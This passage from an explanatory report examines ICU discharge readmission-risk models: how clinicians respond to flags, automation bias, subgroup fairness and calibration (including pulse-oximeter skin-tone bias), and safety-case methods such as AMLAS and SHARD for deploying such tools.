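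The evidence for sending the patient to an intermediate care (step-down) unit is stronger than the evidence for an extra night, but it is hard to interpret. Such units were associated with fewer early returns to intensive care in both Badawi and Breslow's American data and the Japanese data. Part of this advantage may come from how researchers count readmissions. If a patient's breathing worsens in an intermediate unit, staff there may be able to give more support, whereas the same patient on a ward would have to go back to intensive care and would count as a readmission. To settle this, a study would have to compare deaths and days on organ support as well as readmissions.

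Outreach visits on the ward cost the least per patient and have been studied the most, but the results are mixed. Readmission is also an awkward measure of their success, because a good team may send deteriorating patients back to the ICU sooner, as may have happened in the Romanian hospital.

Staff can also look for the cause of the high estimate and treat it. In the Leiden model, a high white cell count puts a patient in a high-risk group, and ICT&health quotes van der Meijden saying that such a warning could lead doctors to find and treat an infection earlier. A blood culture is cheap and doesn't require a bed. If it shows bacteria, antibiotics may help the patient more than a night of observation. This response seems the most promising of the four, but only some risk factors can be treated, and the hospital has not yet tried it with the model.

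For now, clinicians can best use a flag as a reason to check the patient and the discharge plan. Correcting failures such as the missing nutrition plans in the English hospitals is worthwhile even if it does not change the readmission rate.

### Trusting the estimate too much

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. The right weight depends on the model and the hospital. A Chicago doctor who adopted the model's ranking would have done better on average than one who relied on the staff's ratings (AUROC 0.78 against 0.71), so following that model closely would not have been a bias. It would be a mistake to follow a model that closely in a hospital where its AUROC drops to 0.69, as iREAD's did in the eICU hospitals, or for a patient about whom the doctor knows something that the record lacks.

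Van der Meijden also proposes, adapting an earlier study, that less experienced doctors benefit most from prediction models such as PERISCOPE, which predicts infectious complications. The Chicago figures are consistent with this, because interns, at 0.60, had the most to gain from a model. But an intern who can't tell which patients will return probably can't tell when the estimate is wrong either. For example, if the software leaves out a patient's dialysis and shows a 3% risk, an intern may assume the dialysis was counted, whereas a senior doctor may notice the omission.

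The timing of the estimate probably matters as well. A doctor who sees a predicted readmission risk of 3% before examining the patient may look less carefully. The Pacmed Critical study avoids this by having the team judge the patient first, but a low estimate can still lead a doctor to dismiss a doubt. Hospitals could guard against that by asking doctors to enter their own estimate before they see the model's. This would also record how far doctors move towards the model's estimate, and whether they move less when it turns out to be wrong.

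Written test cases would give an answer sooner, because researchers can include wrong estimates on purpose. *Machine Learning Model for Readmission Prediction of Patients With Heart Failure*, a Swedish study protocol, plans to randomise 12 doctors and nurses in a crossover design and give them 20 written heart-failure scenarios, to see whether a readmission tool changes their discharge decisions. The weakness of such tests is that clinicians cannot see the patient, so they lack information that might lead them to disagree with the tool.

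McWilliams and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that subtle changes in how information is presented can have a significant effect on clinical decisions. For example, doctors might respond differently to "12% risk of return or death" and "88% chance of doing well", although the two estimates are the same. A hospital that validates the model without also testing how the screen presents its estimates has checked only part of what influences its doctors.

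### Whether explanations help

Developers often propose explaining a model's predictions to correct misplaced trust in it. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* makes the usual argument that people can inspect an understandable model for racial bias or dangerous correlations, which a black box would hide. This is a good reason to let developers and hospital reviewers see how a model works, but it doesn't establish whether a doctor with ten minutes per patient makes better decisions with a list of reasons on the screen.

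The tool in Connecticut, for example, lists how much each factor raises or lowers a patient's estimated risk of dying in hospital or going to a hospice. For one patient with an estimated risk of 23.8%, the display starts from the average of 7%. It adds 6 percentage points for age, 5 for a high fall-risk score, 2 for agitation, and more for other factors, such as several consultation orders in the past day. It then subtracts points for factors that lower the estimate, such as the patient's average heart rate.

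These factors explain the estimate, but a doctor could easily mistake them for causes of the patient's risk. Doctors can't change a patient's age, and cancelling the consultations would lower the estimate but leave the patient just as ill, because doctors request consultations when they are already worried. The Leiden rule about six or more potassium measurements on the first day has the same limitation. A rising white cell count is more useful because it suggests a test and a possible treatment.

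Explanations should be better at exposing errors in the data. In Cleveland, the model classified some patients as ready for discharge while they were on dialysis. If the display lists "no dialysis" among its reasons, anyone standing beside the dialysis machine can see the mistake, which a figure of 92% alone would not reveal. This works only for errors in the model's inputs. The list cannot include a sign that the model does not use, and a long list of sensible reasons may make the estimate seem more complete than it is.

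The surveyed Dutch doctors wanted explanations, but that doesn't show that explanations would improve their decisions. The shorter stays in Connecticut don't show this either, because the hospitals introduced the estimates, explanations and coloured alerts together. A fair test would randomly show doctors the same estimates with or without explanations, and would include some wrong estimates. If explanations help, doctors will follow the correct estimates more often and the wrong ones less often, whereas explanations that only make the tool more persuasive will lead doctors to follow both more often.

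## Performance across patient subgroups

Risk estimates may be more accurate for some patients than for others. Overall figures can hide this difference, as in the made-up unit where the tool caught 71% of the surgical patients who returned or died but only 29% of the other patients who did. Researchers therefore measure performance separately for subgroups of patients who share a characteristic, such as type of surgery, age, sex, ethnicity or insurance. If the tool is less accurate for groups such as ethnic minorities, it may also add to disadvantages those patients already have.

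### What can differ between groups

A low AUROC within a group means that the tool is poor at telling which patients in that group are more likely to be readmitted. If the risk estimates are poorly calibrated for a group, a doctor who applies a fixed risk threshold will keep too many of its patients in intensive care or discharge too many too early. A high miss rate (100% minus the sensitivity) means that more of the group's patients who will be readmitted go without extra care, and a high false-positive rate (100% minus the specificity) means that more of its other patients may spend unnecessary nights in intensive care.

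A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the hospital has to decide which matters most. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) argue in *KAISEN*, a study of how to audit clinical models, that the choice depends on what staff do with the score. They put the miss rate first for 30-day hospital readmission, because a flag brings a patient extra support. They put calibration first for predictions of death in hospital, because doctors read the percentage itself. A tool that shows ICU doctors a percentage and also sends flags to an outreach nurse needs to do well on both measures.

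### Heart surgery patients in three Dutch hospitals

The best evidence on subgroups at ICU discharge compares heart surgery patients with everyone else. Dam and colleagues, some of whom have ties to Pacmed, reported results for readmission or death within 7 days separately for these two groups. When tested on its own hospital's patients, Amsterdam UMC's model had an AUROC of 0.765 overall, 0.773 for heart surgery patients and only 0.681 for the others.

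Pairs of patients who are easy to rank raise the overall AUROC, as the newborns did in Zhang's study. Heart surgery patients in Amsterdam rarely return or die (2.2%, against 9.2% of the others), and in about half of the patient pairs one had heart surgery and the other did not. The model can rank many of these pairs correctly just by recognising who had heart surgery. It probably did so partly through its most influential input, which was whether staff had measured creatine kinase-MB, an enzyme that leaks from damaged heart muscle. When the researchers left out the heart surgery patients, the main inputs became albumin (a blood protein), heart rate and oxygen therapy. For a doctor choosing between two patients with pneumonia, the model's AUROC is nearer 0.68.

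The percentages varied even more. The table compares the average estimate from each hospital's model with the true rate, before any recalibration.

| Patients | True rate | Maasstad's model | OLVG's model | Amsterdam UMC's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam UMC, heart surgery | 2.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Amsterdam UMC, others | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 8.1% |
| OLVG, heart surgery | 4.3% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
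| OLVG, others | 10.8% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 8.4% |

The two outside models overstated the risk of Amsterdam's heart surgery patients roughly three- to fourfold. The thresholds worked out earlier for the made-up hospital were 5% for a ward visit and 10% for an extra night. A heart patient with the average OLVG estimate of 8.5% would therefore get a visit, although the actual risk of 2.2% is too low to justify one. Patients with estimates of 10% or more would stay another night, and the next planned operation might have to wait for the bed.

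Maasstad's model made the opposite error at OLVG, where it predicted an average risk of 6.7% for patients without heart surgery, but 10.8% returned to the ICU or died. With a 10% threshold, a patient with a predicted risk of 6.7% and an actual risk of 10.8% would go to the ward that evening, though the actual risk is high enough to justify another night in the ICU. Underestimating risk is the more dangerous error, and clinicians could not detect it from the screen.

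Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Maasstad's model predicted an average readmission risk of 6.8% across all Amsterdam patients, fairly close to the true rate of 5.9%, but it predicted nearly three times the actual risk for heart patients and too low a risk for the others. Even Amsterdam's own model, which was almost exactly right on average, predicted a 3.2% risk for heart patients when their true rate was 2.2%.

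Maasstad does no heart surgery, so its model was never trained on patients who had it. OLVG's errors need another explanation, because about half of its patients had come for heart surgery. Dam and colleagues point out that OLVG mostly operates through small incisions and that each hospital has its own protocol for discharging heart patients. The same measurements can therefore indicate different risks in two hospitals a few kilometres apart.

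Within each group, OLVG's model ranked Amsterdam's patients almost as well as the local model did, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.773 for heart surgery patients and 0.661 against 0.681 for the rest. But its overall AUROC was much lower than the local model's, at 0.705 against 0.765. Its predicted risks for heart surgery patients were too close to those for other patients, so it misranked many pairs with one patient from each group, which should have been easy to rank. When a model ranks patients poorly in a new hospital, much of the problem may therefore be poor calibration between groups, which is easier to correct.

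### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

It seems reasonable to ask that a tool make the same errors in every group. When the base rates differ, this is impossible for any realistic tool. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which concerns scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, gives the equation behind this:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

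FPR is the false-positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the miss rate. The equation follows from counting. A share p × (1 − FNR) of all patients have the outcome and are flagged. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of patients wrongly flagged by the share without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose Amsterdam wanted a tool with a miss rate of 50% and a positive predictive value of 16% in both groups.

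| Per 1,000 patients | Heart surgery | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Return or die | 22 | 92 |
| Correctly flagged | 11 | 46 |
| Wrongly flagged | 58 | 242 |
| Do well | 978 | 908 |
| False-positive rate | 6% | 27% |

The hospital could instead hold the miss rate at 50% and the false-positive rate at 20% in both groups. A flagged heart patient would then have a 5% risk of readmission and any other flagged patient a 20% risk, so doctors would have to remember to interpret the same flag differently for each group.

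*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that the gap between false-positive rates of 6% and 27% is not unfair, because a given score is no more likely to be a false alarm for a member of the group with the higher rate. That group's rate is higher only because more of its members are at high risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that the false-positive rate is a poor guide to how well off a group is. If Amsterdam began to send another 1,000 very healthy patients from that group through intensive care after minor operations, and the tool flagged none of them, the group's rate would fall from 27% to 13% even though nobody's care had changed. A developer can sometimes also lower a group's false-positive rate by making its risk estimates less accurate, which helps no one.

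These arguments are convincing for a well-calibrated tool, so the hospital should not try to make the two rates equal. It should still count the 242 wrong flags, because they add work and may lead to extra nights.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model for every group will usually perform differently across groups, because the groups contain different mixes of patients. They propose weighting patients in the whole population to resemble a group's mix, then comparing the model's performance in the group and the weighted population. For example, if the AUROC is lower for older patients and equally low in a population weighted to have the same diagnoses and vital signs, the mix explains the gap. If a gap remains, the model may be missing something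 about older patients. They warn that a badly fitted model can pass this comparison too.

### Equal miss rates near 39%

Fewer studies report results by demographic group, and the largest recent one covers a different outcome. Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, used 415,231 admissions from MIMIC-IV to predict return to any hospital bed within 30 days. Patients returned after 18% of these admissions. The model did not use laboratory results. Adisa tested it on the 62,285 most recent admissions, in 16 groups defined by ethnicity, age, sex or insurance.

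Miss rates ranged from 37% to 41% and were highest among patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and those of other or unknown ethnicity. AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.71. All 16 groups passed Adisa's tests, which allowed gaps of up to 0.05 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in miss rate.

Those tests measure only the gaps between groups. A tool that flagged patients by coin toss would also pass them, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a miss rate of 50% in every group. Of every 1,000 patients in the study, about 180 were readmitted, and the model missed about 70 of them. Spreading these misses evenly across groups is better than concentrating them in one, but it doesn't make the tool safe for any group. A hospital needs to limit both the miss rate and the gap between groups.

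Groups with the same miss rate can have different numbers of missed patients. If a model misses 39% of readmissions, it misses 98 of every 1,000 patients in a group where 25% are readmitted, and 47 of every 1,000 in a group where 12% are. The harm from each miss may also differ, since someone who lives alone and has no family doctor has fewer chances to get help in time.

Adisa attributes the AUROC gap between insurance groups to the complexity of patients' circumstances rather than to bias in the algorithm, but did not test this. The study also doesn't report calibration by group, so it is unclear whether a 20% estimate corresponds to the same actual readmission risk for Medicaid and privately insured patients.

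### Biased measurements

A model can also perform differently across groups because its inputs are wrong for some patients. The clearest example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites an earlier study in which 11.7% of Black patients with readings of 92 to 96% had a true oxygen saturation below 88%, compared with 3.6% of White patients.

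Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. They tested five fingertip oximeters on 903 patients in 24 English ICUs and compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples. At the same true saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

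Even small errors in oximeter readings matter near a cut-off. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 8 to 62% of readings for dark skin, depending on the device, and in 1 to 27% for light skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin. The standard accuracy measure for these devices, which averages errors of all kinds, showed no consistent difference by skin tone.

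The five oximeters were cheap models that the health service had supplied for home use, and Martin and colleagues caution that the results do not apply directly to hospital equipment. They cite a study of a hospital device that also read too high in dark skin, but the study had only 12 patients.

If the bias exists in a hospital's own oximeters, it could enter a readmission model twice. Suppose two patients have a true saturation of 91%, but the oximeter shows 91% for the one with light skin and 93% for the one with dark skin. The nurse gives the first patient more oxygen. The model receives a higher saturation reading and a lower level of oxygen therapy for the second patient, and both make that patient look healthier. In the Dutch study, oxygen therapy was one of the most influential inputs. Arterial blood samples avoid the problem, and many ICU patients have them, though fewer do by the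 day they leave.

Nobody seems to have measured how much oximeter errors change readmission estimates. A hospital could detect a large effect by checking calibration by skin tone, because patients with dark skin would return more often than their estimates implied. This check works only if the hospital records their returns correctly. If ward staff rely on the same oximeters, they may also be slower to send these patients back to intensive care, which could hide the effect.

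### Biased labels

A label is biased when it differs from what the hospital wants to know by more for some groups than for others. Roy and colleagues describe the best-known case, an American tool that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less had been spent on Black patients, so the tool gave them lower scores than equally ill White patients.

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) studied about a million ICU patients in Australia, 3.7% of them Indigenous, and 38,844 in Boston, 11.9% of them African-American. Among patients who survived their hospital stay, minority patients in both countries were more likely to return to intensive care later than majority patients of the same age and sex with similar diagnoses, severity and chronic illness. They were also more likely to survive.

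The researchers suspect that poorer access to family doctors explains both findings. People without good primary care may end up in intensive care with problems that a family doctor could have treated earlier. They would be less ill than typical ICU patients, which would explain the better survival, and they would go home to the same lack of care, which would explain the readmissions. Indigenous Australians were nearly three times as likely as other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but slightly less likely to enter after planned surgery. The excess in readmissions was largest in the same age and admission groups as the excess in first admissions. This pattern fits the explanation, but higher rates of disease could also produce it.

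If the explanation is right, a model trained on such labels could predict readmissions correctly and still mislead a doctor. A high risk estimate would partly reflect the lack of a family doctor, which a clinic appointment might address but another night in intensive care would not.

Missing returns also bias a label if they are more common in one group. The Australian data cover nearly all of the country's ICUs, but the Boston data lack returns to other hospitals. Suppose 10% of patients return in each of two groups, but 40% of the second group's returns are to other hospitals. The recorded rates are then 10% and 6%. A model trained on these records predicts an average risk of 6% for the second group, and a threshold of 8% flags far fewer of its members. As with deaths labelled 0, the usual checks do not detect the error. The excess among African-American patients was larger than the Australian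 one, and missing returns could explain some of it if White patients more often returned to other hospitals.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that checks of a model's performance by group can mislead whenever the way patients enter the data depends on both their group and their outcome. Fixing this requires finding out where the missing patients went, for instance by linking hospitals' records, because no calculation on the existing records alone can correct for it.

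### How many patients a check needs

Even with perfect labels, a hospital may have too few patients to compare groups. The margin of error of a miss rate m is about 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n), where n counts only the patients who had the outcome. In the made-up unit, 70 patients returned or died and the tool missed half of them, so the margin is 12 percentage points either way. A subgroup with a fifth of these patients has only 14. If the tool also missed half of them, the margin is 26 points, and the subgroup's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

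Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take 384 events in the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a fifth of the patients and has the usual 7% base rate, reaching 384 events takes about 27,000 discharges, or 21 years at a unit the size of OLVG's. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the required sample sizes in advance, including for groups of unequal size. Most ICUs will have to combine data with other hospitals that use the same model.

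Estimating false-positive rates takes far less data. The same subgroup has 186 patients without the outcome, so a false-positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of 6 percentage points. A small hospital can therefore learn fairly soon whether it flags one group too often, but it will take longer to learn whether it misses too many of that group's ICU readmissions and deaths, which is the more dangerous error.

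Checking many groups also raises the risk of false findings. With 16 independent checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 56%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all other patients and corrects for the number of comparisons, which for 16 groups lowers the level for each check to about 0.3%. This correction prevents most false findings but makes real gaps harder to detect, so a hospital should choose a few groups in advance for medical or social reasons. Searching the data for groups, as the Leiden rule set does, is a good way to get ideas to test on data from new patients.

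*Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes using a statistical model, rather than each group's own patients alone, to estimate performance in small groups more precisely. One of its two tests used hospital readmission data. The approach is worth trying but least reliable for a group that differs from the others in ways the statistical model does not account for.

### Combinations of characteristics

A tool may work on average for women and for Black patients but still fail Black women with one type of insurance. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) examined such combinations for a model that predicts death in intensive care. The 4,400 stays used to test the model included 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance.

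The model caught 81% of the deaths among Black patients. It caught 94% among Black women on Medicare and 40% among Black women with other insurance. The 40% is based on only five deaths, two of which the model caught, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 77%. Half of the 30 combinations of race, sex and insurance had five deaths or fewer.

False-positive rates also varied among larger groups. In four combinations within the "Other" ethnic category, each with at least 117 patients, the rate ranged from 21% to 37%, compared with 28% for the whole category. Averages by one characteristic can therefore hide real differences, though most combinations have too little data to show them.

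*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers what to conclude when a group is very small. With so little data, someone who assumes the model is fair until proven otherwise will almost never have to change their mind, nor will someone who assumes it is unfair, so the starting assumption decides the result. For a tool that could send patients out of intensive care too early, the cautious assumption is more sensible, and the hospital should describe performance in such groups as unknown.

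### How an audit can fail without warning

An audit may find no gap between patient subgroups because none exists, because it had too few patients, or because it examined the wrong inputs, and the result looks the same in each case. Roy and colleagues tested how often audits miss real gaps. They generated artificial patient records for 16 conditions, with 12,000 patients for each, so that they knew which gaps existed and why. Their figures describe how the audit methods performed and do not measure gaps among real patients.

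Roy and colleagues measured each gap as the difference in miss rate or in false-positive rate, whichever was larger. The gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 conditions. But the smallest age group had so few events that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. For 12 of the 15 characteristics tested, the gap was smaller than the audit could reliably detect. By the same formula, an audit of the made-up unit with 14 events in the smaller group could reliably detect only gaps of about 50 points or more. They recommend printing this limit next to every result, which takes almost no effort and would prevent much false reassurance.

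They also tested a method that looks for the cause of a gap by changing selected inputs and checking how the estimates respond. When they gave it the right inputs, it identified the cause in all 144 cases. When they gave it unrelated inputs, it failed in all 48 cases where the model was the cause. In 36 of these it reported no material gap, and in the other 12 it attributed the gap to label errors. A hospital that looked for oximeter bias by varying patients' ages could miss it in the same way.

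Averages also hid large calibration errors within patient groups. The typical error was about 7 percentage points, but it was 34 in the worst part of the risk range. For ICU discharge, hospitals need to check calibration separately around their decision threshold, because errors there change decisions.

### What a hospital can do about a gap

When the predicted percentages are wrong, the natural remedy is to recalibrate the model separately for each group. A single correction for all patients would not have fixed OLVG's model in Amsterdam, because it would change every 9% estimate to the same new figure, whether or not the patient had had heart surgery. Separate corrections can lower the estimates for heart surgery patients and leave the others nearly unchanged. This requires enough events in each group. Amsterdam has enough for heart surgery, with about 160 in its full data, but few hospitals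 have enough for small ethnic groups.

Better calibration does not reliably make error rates more equal across groups. In the artificial data, recalibrating by group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, from 51 points to 22 on average.

Separate thresholds can keep lower-risk patients in intensive care while higher-risk patients leave. If the estimates follow the two bell curves used earlier, catching half of the returns and deaths in each Amsterdam group would require a threshold of about 3% for heart surgery patients and 13% for the others. A heart surgery patient with a 4% risk would stay another night while another patient with a 12% risk went to the ward. If the extra night works equally well for both, this gives beds to the patients who need them less. Separate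 thresholds make more sense when the hospital knows that a group's estimates are too low and cannot correct them. They also require staff to record each patient's group, and thresholds based on ethnicity or sex raise legal questions about discrimination.

Collecting more data is the most popular suggestion for improving performance in patient subgroups, but its effect is the least predictable. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 from another. For Black patients, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points with the best choice of added hospital and fell by 4.1 with the worst. Neither the number of Black patients in the added data nor their similarity to those at the first hospital predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall. Added data tended to help when it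 brought the share of patients predicted to have the outcome closer to the true share.

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining new data with recalibration works best and also improves the worst case. Their results support the second claim only for White patients. With recalibration, the worst-case loss grew from 4.1 to 5.9 points for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13.0 points for the "Other" group. Their recalibration used only 200 patients and applied the same correction to everyone, which may be why it failed for the smaller groups. In the Dutch study, pooling two hospitals' data raised the AUROC in Amsterdam only slightly, from 0.705 for the better of the two separate models to 0.711.

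Developers can also give some patients more weight during training. In the study by Al Noman and colleagues, a model trained this way missed more than half of the deaths in the typical ethnic group, while the original model caught most of them. The reweighted model still had good accuracy, a good AUROC and almost no false positives in any group, so it would have seemed the fairest of all the models to anyone who looked only at false positives.

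A hospital can also withhold the estimate when a patient is unlike those in the training data. Dam and colleagues built a detector for such patients with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. It does this well for the kinds of patients it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error marks an unfamiliar one. All the prediction models ranked patients less well among the 1% with the largest errors. The detectors trained at Maasstad and OLVG agreed only moderately about which OLVG patients were unusual (a correlation of 0.48), but agreed much better once the researchers left out heart surgery (0.87).

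The detector is useful for a hospital like Maasstad, whose model was trained without any heart surgery patients. It would probably not have prevented the largest error in the study, though. Heart surgery patients were well represented in the training data of OLVG's model, which still overstated the risk for Amsterdam's heart surgery patients nearly fourfold. The detector only compares patients' measurements, so it cannot detect that the same measurements carry a different risk in another hospital.

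When the tool withholds an estimate, the screen should display a message saying so, since a blank space is easy to mistake for a low risk. The hospital should also track which patients get no estimate. If most of them belong to one group, the detector has protected that group from bad estimates but also excluded it from whatever benefit the tool brings to everyone else.

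## Safety cases, monitoring and regulation

To decide whether to switch on a readmission tool, a hospital has to connect the tool's accuracy for different patients and the number of alerts it sends to what could happen to its own patients. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and aerospace industries write this kind of reasoning down in a safety case. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, define a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use.

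Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety claim, unlike a performance claim, holds only for a particular system, role, environment and set of hazards. The same readmission model can be harmless where doctors look at its estimate after deciding on a discharge, but dangerous where a low estimate prompts the discharge. A developer can therefore supply only part of the safety case. The rest must address the specific hospital using the model, such as OLVG, including its intensivists and wards.

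### Building the argument

A safety case starts from one claim, for example that using the tool at discharge puts patients at no greater risk than working without it. The writers divide this into smaller claims until a test result or a record can support each one. Many draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. The assumptions are worth recording because they can fail later, even if the software stays the same. For example, if the argument assumes that doctors judge the patient before they open the estimate, and six months later most of them open it first, part of the argument no longer holds.

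Paterson and colleagues, who work at the University of York, developed a method for building such arguments about machine-learning components. They call it AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. A team applying its six stages to a readmission tool might do the following:

1. State what the tool is for, who will use it and which hazards it could contribute to.
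2. Turn those hazards into measurable requirements, for example that estimates between 5% and 15% are within 2 percentage points of the true rate on average.
3. Check that the training data include the kinds of patients the hospital treats, and that the labels do not count deaths as recoveries.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way of training it.
5. Test the model against the requirements on patients whose data did not train it.
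6. Check that it still meets them on live data, inside the hospital's own software.

The team works through these stages while it builds the model, and may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. If the tests in stage 5 show that estimates are too low for patients with kidney failure, the team may need more data on them.

The worked example in the AMLAS paper is a road-sign detector for a self-driving car, which can enter a junction at speed if the detector misses a stop sign. A readmission estimate affects patients only through the doctor who reads it, so much of the danger lies outside the model. AMLAS can support the claim that the estimates are accurate enough, but a doctor may still trust them too much.

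The York group's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, published in 2025, covers the whole system. A balanced argument considers safety together with ethical questions such as fairness and privacy. An integrated argument connects the technical evidence, including an AMLAS case for the model, to those wider claims. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, such as matching effort to risk. At ICU discharge, the balance has to include the patient waiting for a bed, because an argument that considered only the patients already in intensive care would favour keeping all of them another night.

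### An illustration: a patient who leaves too early

The example below is invented and does not describe OLVG's actual safety documents. Suppose OLVG wants to show intensivists its own model's estimate as a second opinion after they have judged a patient ready for the ward. The hazard is that a patient leaves intensive care too early after a low estimate.

| Cause | Safeguard | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
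| The software misses a treatment, such as dialysis | The screen lists the treatments that the model has counted | A comparison of the screen with the bedside for 200 patients | A later software update could bring in new errors |
| The estimates are too low for one group of patients | The hospital trains the model on its own patients and checks calibration by group | Dam and colleagues' test, with an average estimate of 9.9% and a true rate of 10.8% in patients without heart surgery | Smaller groups have too few returns and deaths to check |
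| The patient has a warning sign that the model has no input for | The team judges the patient first, and a nurse's concern leads to another examination | Notes of each concern and the response to it | Nurses may keep quiet once they have seen a low estimate |
| The doctor gives a low estimate too much weight | Doctors enter their own estimate before they see the model's | A test with written cases, some with deliberately wrong estimates | Doctors may behave differently with real patients |
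| The patient gets worse after the model has run | The estimate disappears after six hours | A software test | Six hours is a guess |

Only the calibration figures in this table are real. OLVG would have to produce the other evidence itself, and evidence on how doctors respond to a low estimate would be the hardest to get.

Several safeguards also depend on the same doctor. Suppose the doctor's first judgment misses a problem in 10% of cases, and the doctor's response to a nurse's concern also fails in 10%. If the two fail independently, both fail in 1% of cases. But a doctor rushing to free a bed may skip both checks on the same evening, so the true figure could be close to 10%.

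Even with these gaps, OLVG could reasonably accept the tool as a second opinion that sometimes adds caution, but not as a reason to discharge patients sooner. The table contains no evidence about patients who leave earlier than they would have without the tool.

The table also covers only half of the problem. *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Ozturk, 2025), a York thesis on a model that predicts heart attacks in people with type 2 diabetes, uses a bow-tie diagram. The diagram has the hazard in the middle, the causes and the safeguards against them on the left, and the consequences and whatever can limit them on the right. For a patient who has left the ICU too early, the safeguards on the right include early warning scores on the ward, a visit from an ICU nurse the next day and a free bed to return to. These matter more here than in many other systems because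 a realistic tool will miss about half of the patients who return or die, even when everything works as designed.

### Looking for failures nobody has reported

Most of the causes in the table are failures researchers have already seen or feared. To find others, engineers can take each piece of information in a system and ask how it could go wrong. SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) provides a short list of guide words for this. Ozturk used it to derive safety requirements for the heart-attack model. The next table applies SHARD to the risk estimate.

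| Guide word | Example | Possible harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The laboratory connection fails and no estimate appears | The doctor takes the blank space for a low risk | Show a message that there is no estimate, and why |
| Unwanted | An estimate appears for a patient who is still on a ventilator | The doctor considers a discharge because of a figure that the model's training cannot support | Show estimates only for patients whom the team has marked as candidates |
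| Early | The model runs at 6 a.m. and the patient develops a fever at noon | The doctor relies on the morning's 4% | Show the time, and run the model again before the patient leaves |
| Late | The estimate arrives after the ward has collected the patient | A high risk comes to light when it is hardest to act on | Have the estimate ready for the morning round |
| Wrong value | The laboratory changes the unit for urea, and a patient at 14% gets an estimate of 4% | The patient leaves without extra care | Reject implausible values and check the units after every change |

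Wrong values are most dangerous when they look ordinary. A doctor would ignore an estimated readmission risk of 96% for a patient who was sitting up and eating breakfast. A wrong estimate of 4% would look like most of the others on the screen, so the software has to catch the error.

SHARD is a good way to find faults in the estimate itself, but it can easily miss cases where a doctor misuses a correct estimate, so the hospital also needs to watch people using the screen.

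Ozturk also tested how the model performed as more values were missing for selected inputs, which is a useful way to prepare for a failed data connection. The thesis leaves external validation and assurance over the tool's working life to future work, so it demonstrates the method but is not evidence that the model is safe for clinical use.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Safety cases take months to write, and the people who write them usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that something is safe tend to collect evidence that it is.

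The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people working on it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that this weakened their work. ICU staff could make a similar mistake, since about 93 of every 100 patients do well after discharge whatever the tool shows.

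Templates add to the danger. AMLAS supplies standard arguments with blanks for each system's details, and a hospital could fill in its own name without adapting the rest. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can have dangerous results.

The Haddon-Cave review still supported safety cases but asked for shorter ones that an organisation writes for itself and its staff can understand. Ozturk reports that the safety case for the heart-attack model influenced design choices, including how the model dealt with the rarity of heart attacks, as it should if it is more than paperwork. A hospital can check its own safety case by asking what it has changed, such as a threshold, a screen or the list of patients who get an estimate. It can also ask a colleague with no stake in the project to write the strongest argument that the tool is unsafe.

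The objection has some merit, because there is little direct evidence that hospitals with safety cases harm fewer patients. But a hospital that relies on test results alone has the same gaps in its evidence and is less likely to notice them.

### Before doctors see the estimates

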